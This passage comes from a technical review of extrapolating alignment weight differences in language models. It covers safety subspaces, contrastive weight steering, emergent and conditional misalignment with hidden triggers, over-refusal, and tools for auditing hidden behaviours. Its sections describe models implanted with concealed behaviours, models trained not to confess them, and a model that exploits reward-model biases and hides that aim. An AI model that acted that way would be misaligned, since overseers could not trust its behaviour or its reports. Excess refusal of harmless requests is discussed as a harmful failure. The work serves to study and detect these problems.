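$$P_k=U_kU_k^{\top},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{kept}}=P_k\,\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{rest}}=(I-P_k)\,\Delta W$$

split a later weight change $\Delta W$ into the part inside the supposed safety subspace and the part outside it. The researchers trained the models further on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, then kept only one part of the update. As controls, they used random directions from the same difference and directions from a random matrix.

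If the top directions were specific to safety, harmful updates should lie in them more than mathematical updates do, but they didn't. The share of an update's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions for both kinds of update, and for the random controls too.

But the part inside the top directions had more effect on behaviour. The percentages below show how much of the full update's effect remained when only a quarter of the directions were kept. They are calculated from Ponkshe and colleagues' scores for the aligned models, and the mathematics figures are rough because the accuracies have only two decimals.

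| Model | Gain on GSM8K: top quarter | Random quarter | Rise in harmfulness: top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strengthen both useful and harmful learning, and so reflect general sensitivity rather than safety. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three models, the top directions strengthened harmful learning more than mathematics learning, so they may partly separate harmful from useful learning, which the conclusion does not account for.

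They also trained on a mixture that was 20% harmful, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical accuracy. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Removing random directions would therefore have been a better way to filter out the harmful part of an update.

A further test compared updates directly. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the main directions of two updates, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions each, their overlap is

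$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)},$$

which is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Harmful training should overlap most with alignment training if both act on a common safety subspace. Instead, the largest overlap was between harmful and mathematical training. With the models tuned only on safe answers, it was between safety and mathematical training.

The results were similar for a Llama model that the researchers had tuned for safety with DPO. This matters because the differences for the other models came from supervised training or from all the training between the base and aligned models. After projection, the models refused only 3 to 6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous.

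### Safety directions that can still be used

Other researchers have found directions that change safety reliably. In *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 1.5% to 95.5%. Training on a single refusal for ten epochs lowered that share to 0%. The same repair worked after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and left the model's GSM8K accuracy at 84.9%.

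To explain this, Zhang and colleagues decomposed the gradient of the loss on safe answers. A few directions accounted for most of it, and they pointed almost opposite to the gradients from harmful training. Such a gradient is useful when computed on a damaged model, whose refusals have plenty of room to improve. This doesn't show that a weight difference saved from the original alignment training contains only safety changes, or that it would work as well on a model that already refuses.

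The overlap measure can also miss this kind of opposition. Reversing an update leaves its main directions unchanged, so two updates with opposite effects can have an overlap of 1. The measure also compares only the output side of each weight matrix, and ignores which inputs trigger the change. Suppose safety training and mathematical training change a matrix by

$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{math}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

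The safety change and the mathematical change write to the same output, so their output overlap is 1. But the safety change responds only to the first input, and the mathematical change responds only to the second. Their inner product is therefore zero, and scaling one doesn't affect the output for the other's input.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found evidence of this separation by input. They trained small models on artificial tasks and ran similar tests on Llama 2 and 3. Safety training, including DPO, made small changes to the weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs, and extrapolating along the difference preserved performance on safe ones. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, worked because they produced internal activations similar to those of safe inputs, so the weight change had little effect on them.

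The studies are therefore compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar point about activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. Steering can control refusal in one fixed model, but this doesn't show that there is a subspace that contains only safety and stays that way through further training. Removing or protecting safety alone requires such a subspace, but extrapolation can work without one as long as safety improves along the line and the side effects are acceptable.

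### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

Instead of looking for safety inside an existing difference, developers can train models specifically to isolate it. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, call their method contrastive weight steering. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another copy to show its opposite, then subtract:

$$w=(\theta_+-\theta_0)-(\theta_--\theta_0)=\theta_+-\theta_-.$$

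Adding a multiple of $w$ to a model should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait.

Suppose the first weight controls the format of answers and the second controls sycophancy. Fine-tuning one copy of the model to be sycophantic changes the weights by (3, 2), and fine-tuning another copy to be the opposite changes them by (3, −2). The first difference alone has a cosine of only 0.55 with the sycophancy direction, because much of the change affects format. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves (0, 4), which affects only sycophancy.

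The subtraction cancels only what the two copies have in common. If the opposite copy had changed by (2, −2), because its training answers were shorter, the result would be (1, 4) and would still lengthen answers. The experiments with ExPO showed that length is a likely side effect. Random noise doesn't cancel either. If the noise in the two runs is independent, subtraction increases it by a factor of about 1.4, while the wanted part doubles.

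Fierro and Roger created matched training data by using system prompts to instruct the model to show the trait or its opposite while answering simple questions, then removing those prompts before training. Weight steering often generalized better to unfamiliar tests than activation steering before it began to damage general abilities. On sycophancy, it was better at changing the substance of an answer, not just its tone. It could also make a model misaligned, including on multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions, where activation steering was less effective.

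Fine-tuning on a specific task had made models more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the unwanted direction also partly reversed these side effects while preserving the gains on the task. In one experiment, the researchers disguised harmful questions as school mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals on these, while activation steering based on the same refusal data didn't. Mixing refusals into the training data also worked surprisingly well.

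These results are encouraging for deliberately built directions, but they don't show whether an ordinary preference-training difference isolates its target equally well. The tasks were simple, the comparison covered one main method of activation steering, and the tests for side effects were mostly narrow multiple-choice questions. In addition, the two copies can represent only a contrast that the developers know how to describe, so the direction may leave out forms of misalignment they haven't recognised. Better testing can't easily fix this problem.

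### Narrow training with broad effects

A contrast can also contain more than its training data suggest. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Labelling the weight difference from that training "insecure code" would miss its most important effect, the misalignment outside coding.

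One explanation is that the general behaviour is easier to learn than the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment reaches a lower loss on the training data. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds of a bad answer in training are $2w_g+w_n$, where $w_g$ controls bad behaviour everywhere and $w_n$ controls it only on the training task. After a gradient step, the difference in $(w_g, w_n)$ is proportional to (2, 1). The general weight accounts for four fifths of the increase in log-odds, even though the narrow weight could have produced the same answers alone.

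In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that whether this happens depends on the training method. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure code dataset with LoRA, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. At a fixed learning rate, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% with the smallest adapters to 1.3% with the largest. They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure code separately and so relies on a general tendency that the model already has.

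Full training doesn't reliably prevent the problem, though. After full training on bad medical advice, about 22% of the model's answers were misaligned. The same training method can therefore produce a mostly narrow difference on one dataset and a broad one on another.

Removing the general direction doesn't reliably reduce misalignment either. Drake and Eberstadt found that deleting it from the activations of a model trained on overtly harmful data cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. But when they steered the model away from that direction during full training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from 24% to 50%. Training can apparently produce the same behaviour in another way.

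A misalignment direction from one dataset does not always apply to another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.77 between the activation directions from models trained on bad medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Deleting the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but deleting the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. These results concern directions in activations, not weights, so they don't directly test weight steering, but they make it risky to assume that a direction built from one dataset will work against every kind of misalignment.

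### If the direction turns during training

The choice of starting checkpoint for a difference matters more if the learned direction changes abruptly. Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a very small LoRA adapter and reported a sharp transition to misalignment, along with a sudden rotation of the direction the adapter had learned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. If $v_t$ is one of the adapter's vectors at step $t$, their measure of rotation is

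$$c_t=\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

It is −1 on a straight path, 0 at a right-angled turn and 1 if the path reverses.

The rotation measure spiked around step 200 of the first risky phase, but the spike didn't match the misalignment scores. It also didn't recur in later phases, when the measure repeatedly rose and fell whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This is a good reason not to treat rotation as a reliable sign of misalignment, but it doesn't rule out a link in Turner and colleagues' setting. Rao and colleagues studied only one model and, according to the paper's labels, compared the smallest adapter's rotation with misalignment scores from a larger adapter.

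The measure $c_t$ is hard to interpret. If training becomes mostly random noise, the movements before and after a step are nearly at right angles, so $c_t$ rises towards 0 even though the average direction hasn't changed. A misalignment score, such as a refusal rate, can also jump while the weights move in a straight line.

Rao and colleagues also found that answer length had confounded an early result. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model almost completely, after which it resisted further misalignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths matched, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. The difference between the two original checkpoints would therefore have reflected length as well as safety.

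*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a more gradual pattern. In most of its experiments, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss on the training data fell. The increase can still look sudden when plotted against training steps, because in some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

If a real rotation does occur, its effect on the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose training first moves one weight from 0 to 4, then turns and moves a second weight from 0 to 2, and only the second weight causes misalignment:

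| Stretch covered by the difference | Difference | Cosine with the final direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start to turn | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Start to end | (4, 2) | 0.45 |
| Turn to end | (0, 2) | 1 |

Extrapolating the early difference would never reveal the misalignment. The difference for the whole run contains it, but mixed with twice as much movement from before the turn. Only the late difference estimates the current direction well. Testing an early checkpoint, or an extrapolated version of it, therefore can't rule out behaviour introduced later in the run.

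### Behaviour on rare inputs

Some behaviours appear only in response to unusual inputs and have little effect on the average preference gradient. Suppose 20 of 200,000 preference pairs concern a rare situation. The improvement direction is (1, −0.001) for ordinary pairs and (0, 1) for the rare ones. If every pair has the same weight, the average direction is about (1, −0.0009). Moving the model in this direction makes the rare behaviour slightly worse, because a small side effect of the ordinary pairs outweighs the direct signal from the rare ones.

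DPO can eventually correct this, since it gives less weight to pairs the model has learned. If the weight on ordinary pairs falls from 0.5 to 0.02 while the weight on rare pairs stays at 0.5, the second component becomes positive. By then, the difference already includes many early steps in the other direction. If the rare situation never occurs in the data, reweighting can't help.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that standard tests can miss such behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients; the other recipes were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

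Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. GPT-4o's misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

Further training on good behaviour reduced the problem but didn't quite remove it. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without it. The rate with the prompt is still low, so the later alignment training clearly helped on the rare inputs. But measuring $\Omega$ only on ordinary questions wouldn't have shown whether the last part of that training was still improving answers to the rare inputs.

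Results from Li and colleagues make the pattern less surprising. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, they found that the closer a prompt was to the harmful training data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

It may be possible to find rare misbehaviour by examining the weights instead of waiting for a prompt that triggers it. Fierro and Roger compared weight changes from fine-tuning with an "evil" direction built by contrastive steering. With a few exceptions, they could use cosine similarity to identify the changes that came from datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

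The choice of reference direction could matter a great deal for such a detector. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of each weight change lay along a misalignment direction taken from their models' own bad answers. For LoRA training on insecure code, this share was 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. When they used a direction built separately from prompts asking for bad behaviour, the share was between 1.0 and 1.5 times the chance level for every model. The signal was strong only when they already had examples of the misbehaviour, which a developer looking for a hidden problem would lack.

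### Refusing too much

Scaling up a safety difference can also make a model refuse harmless requests, partly because harmful training examples contain many harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) cites "inject", "drop" and "execute", which can suggest an attack but are ordinary terms in database programming. A model that learns to refuse requests containing these words will also refuse ordinary programming requests that use them.

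This happens even without extrapolation. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that after standard training on fixed refusals, a model wrongly refused 9.2% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest but refused only 76.0% of the 200 unsafe ones.

Suppose safety training raises the log-odds of refusal by 4 for harmful requests and by 1 for harmless requests that contain a suspicious word. If the difference acts linearly on the log-odds, extrapolation has the following effect:

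| | Before training | After training | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 27% | 95% | 99.9% | 99.998% |
| Refuses harmless requests with a suspicious word | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Training mostly had the effects the developers wanted, but extrapolating further in the same direction does mostly harm because the model already refuses nearly all harmful requests. The direction's ratio of good to bad effects on the log-odds is the same in both cases.

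Zhang and colleagues found a limit of this kind when they scaled a safety correction. Above a factor of 1.2, the model began to refuse too much. This can still be consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that extrapolation preserved performance on safe inputs. If only a small share of safe inputs resemble harmful ones, a large rise in refusals on those inputs hardly changes the average.

*EnchTable* (2025) transfers safety to a model fine-tuned for another task. It scales the safety difference to a length similar to the task difference's so that neither overwhelms the other, though length is only a rough guide to a difference's effect.

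Changing the data deals with the cause more directly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* extracts the harmless parts of harmful examples and uses them to write harmless requests for the model to answer during safety training. For Llama 2, this led to far fewer wrongful refusals than adding general instructions from Alpaca, and still improved safety on harmful prompts. General instructions seldom contain the words that trigger refusals, so training on them does little to teach the model when those words are harmless.

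## How to test a difference before relying on it

Anyone with both checkpoints and some held-out preference pairs can test all four versions of the claim. The slope of the loss tests (a) and (b), the cosine between the difference and the gradient tests (c), and the curvature and the linearization gap test (d). These measurements don't cover refusals or answer length, so developers also need to score the extrapolated model's answers.

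### The slope at both checkpoints

Let $L$ be the DPO loss, or another differentiable preference loss, on pairs that the model did not train on. The slope along the difference is

$$b(\theta)=-\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta,$$

which is positive if the loss falls as the weights move along $\Delta\theta$. It is an average over pairs, so the spread between pairs gives a standard error. If the values for 2,000 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error is 0.01, and a slope of 0.01 could easily be noise.

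With 2,000 pairs, the gradient at each checkpoint takes about as much computation as 16 training steps of 128 pairs. Developers who lack the memory for gradients can use forward passes alone:

$$b(\theta)\approx\frac{L(\theta-\epsilon\Delta\theta)-L(\theta+\epsilon\Delta\theta)}{2\epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ around 0.05. The shifted weights need 32-bit storage. If training moved a weight by a single 16-bit rounding step, adding 5% of that change in 16-bit format leaves the weight where it was.

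If the slope is positive at $\theta_0$ but not at $\theta_1$, training went past the peak along this line. If the slope at $\theta_1$ is positive on the training pairs but not on held-out ones, the model has probably overfitted.

### The cosine, corrected for noise

A measured gradient is noisy, so its cosine with the difference is too low. Suppose two separate batches of held-out pairs give gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ with a cosine of $\rho$. If their errors are independent, each has a cosine of about $\sqrt\rho$ with the true gradient, and the corrected cosine is

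$$\cos(\Delta\theta,-\nabla L)\approx\frac{\cos(\Delta\theta,-g_1)}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

A measured cosine of 0.004 with $\rho=0.04$ therefore suggests a true cosine of about 0.02. If $\rho$ is close to zero, the batches were too small to test the difference.

To allow for Adam's rescaling, let $P$ be the matrix by which the optimizer multiplies the gradient $g$, and compute

$$\frac{-g\cdot\Delta\theta}{\lVert P^{1/2}g\rVert\;\lVert P^{-1/2}\Delta\theta\rVert}.$$

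In the earlier example where Adam's scaling made the difference point directly at the minimum, the raw cosine is 0.77 and the rescaled cosine is 1, so the optimizer accounts for the whole mismatch. The test requires two large-batch gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which developers can re-estimate from minibatch gradients if they didn't save them. If the cosine is still near the chance level after both corrections, the difference is a poor substitute for the gradient.

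### How far the curvature allows

The curvature along the difference is $c=\Delta\theta^{\top}H(\theta_1)\,\Delta\theta$, and to second order

$$L(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx L(\theta_1)-\alpha b+\tfrac12\alpha^2c.$$

If $b$ and $c$ are positive, the loss is lowest at $\alpha=b/c$ and returns to its starting value at $2b/c$. A $b/c$ much smaller than the intended $\alpha$ is a bad sign. If $c$ is zero or negative, the formula sets no limit on $\alpha$, but the loss may still rise at larger values.

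A Hessian-vector product gives $H\Delta\theta$ using as much compute as a few gradients. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that the fast attention code in large models typically doesn't implement the second derivatives this requires. One alternative is to measure the slope twice and compute $c\approx[b(\theta_1)-b(\theta_1+\epsilon\Delta\theta)]/\epsilon$.

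Another option is the line search that Kalra and colleagues used, which doubles or halves a trial step until the loss crosses its starting value, then narrows down the crossing point. It usually took five or six forward passes. They applied it to the optimizer's next update, but it works for any direction. On a quadratic loss it finds $2b/c$, so the best $\alpha$ is half the result.

Kalra and colleagues also measured how far a model could move along the update for one loss before a different loss rose. When they continued training OLMo 2 on a mixture that included mathematics, GSM8K scores were better with steps long enough to raise the pretraining loss, while MMLU scores were better with shorter steps. The same test could be applied to an alignment difference, with the negative log-probability of refusing harmful requests as the second loss.

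### The linearization gap

The next test compares the actual changes in log-probability with those that the linearized model predicts. Write $\ell_\theta(y)$ for the log-probability of an answer. Over the preferred and rejected answers in the held-out pairs, the relative gap is

$$E=\frac{\sum_y\big(\ell_{\theta_1}(y)-\ell_{\theta_0}(y)-\nabla\ell_{\theta_0}(y)\cdot\Delta\theta\big)^2}{\sum_y\big(\ell_{\theta_1}(y)-\ell_{\theta_0}(y)\big)^2}.$$

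The gradient term is approximately $[\ell_{\theta_0+\epsilon\Delta\theta}(y)-\ell_{\theta_0}(y)]/\epsilon$, so the test needs only forward passes at three sets of weights. If the linearized model predicts half of every change, $E$ is 0.25. Predictions beyond $\theta_1$ would then be unreliable, although extrapolation might still help.

Measuring the gap is more practical than using the bound from Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, because the bound's constants are very hard to compute for a large model.

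### Whether two differences agree

Developers can also train from $\theta_0$ on two random halves of the data and compute the cosine between the resulting differences. Together the two runs use about as much compute as one full run. A low cosine means that much of each difference comes from noise or from the particular examples.

If a checkpoint was saved partway through the original run, the difference can be tested with less compute by measuring the cosine similarity between the weight changes before and after that checkpoint. If the similarity is low, the later change is probably the better one to extrapolate.

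Different kinds of training can change the weights in almost unrelated directions. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports cosine similarities between −0.02 and −0.06 when comparing the weight changes from reasoning training with those from a later training stage. A difference that covers several stages may therefore be a poor estimate of the last stage's direction.

The differences from two halves of the data can agree closely even when their shared direction is bad. For example, if preferred answers are longer in both halves, both differences will make answers longer.

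### Sweeping the coefficient

The last test is to generate answers at several values of $\alpha$, including a small negative one, and score them separately for preference, length, mathematics and knowledge, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. Six values and 3,000 prompts require 18,000 answers. A bad result is a sharp change in any score before the preference score reaches its best value. A steep rise in length at a small $\alpha$ suggests that the difference contains a length bias.

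Harmful requests also need separate categories, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,523 prompts from four safety benchmarks into 13 categories. The largest, violence and weapons, had 327 prompts, but political persuasion had only 20, so a single answer changes its compliance rate by 5 percentage points.

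The score used to choose $\alpha$ should not also be used to judge the result, partly because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If ten models are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1 point, the top scorer will appear about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Scoring the chosen model again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

Testing on new prompts doesn't prevent extrapolation from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. A reward model that overrates long answers will favour an $\alpha$ that makes answers too long, and will score those answers highly on new prompts too. The final judge therefore has to be a different one, as it was when Zheng and colleagues tested the released models, and should preferably have different biases.

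### An invented case

The model and all the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained a model with DPO and measures a held-out slope of 0.24 at $\theta_0$ and 0.04 at $\theta_1$, with a standard error of 0.01. The curvature is 0.20, so the best $\alpha$ for the preference loss is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. A sweep gives these results:

| | α = −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
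| Held-out preference loss | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.550 | 0.549 | 0.550 | 0.553 |
| Reward score | 5.05 | 5.20 | 5.32 | 5.41 | 5.47 | 5.50 |
| Answer length, tokens | 330 | 340 | 355 | 375 | 405 | 450 |
| Mathematics | 71% | 71% | 71% | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Harmful requests complied with | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Average log-odds of refusing harmful requests | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

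The log-odds fall steadily, but compliance jumps suddenly at $\alpha=0.3$ because the model always gives the more likely response and the log-odds for individual harmful requests lie within 0.5 of the average.

Each test would have told the developer something different:

- The slopes correctly show that a short step lowers the preference loss. They contain no information about refusal.
- The corrected cosine with the gradient is 0.02. The difference is a poor copy of the gradient, but this doesn't prevent a short extrapolation from helping.
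- The curvature gives the right $\alpha$ for the preference loss. The line search finds 0.4, and a developer who forgot to halve it would release a model that never refuses.
- The linearization gap is only 0.03 on the preference pairs and equally small on refusals. The log-odds of refusing fall by 10 per unit of $\alpha$ from a starting value of 3, so they should reach zero at about 0.3. The developer could have predicted the failure without generating an answer.
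- Differences from two halves of the data have a cosine of 0.6, and both lower the log-odds of refusing. The harmful effect is as reproducible as the useful one.
- The sweep reveals the failure, but only because it scores harmful requests separately and goes as far as 0.3. Choosing $\alpha$ by reward alone would select 0.4.

Extrapolation at $\alpha=0.2$ leaves little safety margin, even though it seems to do little harm. If the model sampled its responses instead of always giving the more likely one, it would comply with about 27% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without extrapolation. Extrapolation would lower the preference loss by only 0.004, after training lowered it by 0.14. The developer would do better to add refusals to the training data than to extrapolate this model.

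### Rare prompts

A smooth sweep on common prompts is weak evidence about rare ones. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if extrapolation raises the behaviour's rate on those prompts from 0% to 100%, its average rate over all prompts rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

Asking more ordinary questions may not help much. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention a particular topic only after a secret code. They asked each model 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the topic. The guesses for Qwen3-4B averaged 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means almost unrelated. An AI agent that could send up to 100 queries to the original and fine-tuned models also did poorly.

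### Asking a model what changed

Goel and colleagues developed Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) to identify what a model learned in fine-tuning from the weight difference. They fine-tune many copies of a model on known topics, then train a single LoRA adapter that makes each copy name its topic when asked. Adding the adapter to a new fine-tuned model should make that model describe how fine-tuning changed it.

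The adapter was trained on 4,660 models with hidden topics, then tested on 100 others without the secret codes. It averaged 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B. It also worked with kinds of triggers it hadn't seen in training. A second adapter, trained to summarise the news stories a model had learned, scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

Neither adapter was useful for the other's task, with scores between 1.08 and 1.25. For all five models, adapters trained to report the secret codes instead of the topics got none of the 100 right. DIT can therefore reveal a hidden behaviour without revealing which prompts cause it. Ordinary preference training is also harder to describe than these examples, because it changes many behaviours at once.

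In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models and more varied behaviours. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator using the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

The most relevant test of the adapters used a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. With an adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours, compared with 2 without one, but it never mentioned its underlying aim of getting high reward scores. Adapters also often make models report behaviours they don't have, so developers need to test for each reported behaviour.

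These adapters are sensitive to how the model was fine-tuned. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that accuracy fell when the learning rate or length of training differed from those the adapter was trained on. Adding averages of fine-tuned models to the adapter's training data raised the share of correct self-reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. The paper says larger changes, such as from supervised training to reinforcement learning, remain difficult.

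Unintended safety changes are harder to report than implanted behaviours. Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to report whether each of 213 public fine-tuned models had become safer, riskier or neither. On new models and new categories of harm, their best method was right 56.3% of the time for Qwen models and 51.9% for Gemma models, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer from the training data. For now, running the benchmarks is much safer than relying on these reports.

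Other methods compare the two models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely, which can reveal what the model was trained to do. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) has a language model read both models' answers to the same prompts and suggest how the models differ. This can reveal changes that no benchmark was designed to measure, but only if they appear in the sampled answers.

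*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods based on weights, activations and outputs, and finds that someone hiding a behaviour could defeat any one of them. The paper also describes control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent signs of hidden behaviour showed up in the controls too, so they came from ordinary fine-tuning. For a preference-training difference, a useful control would be a second run with the preferred and rejected labels shuffled. Anything a method detects in both runs probably doesn't come from the preferences.
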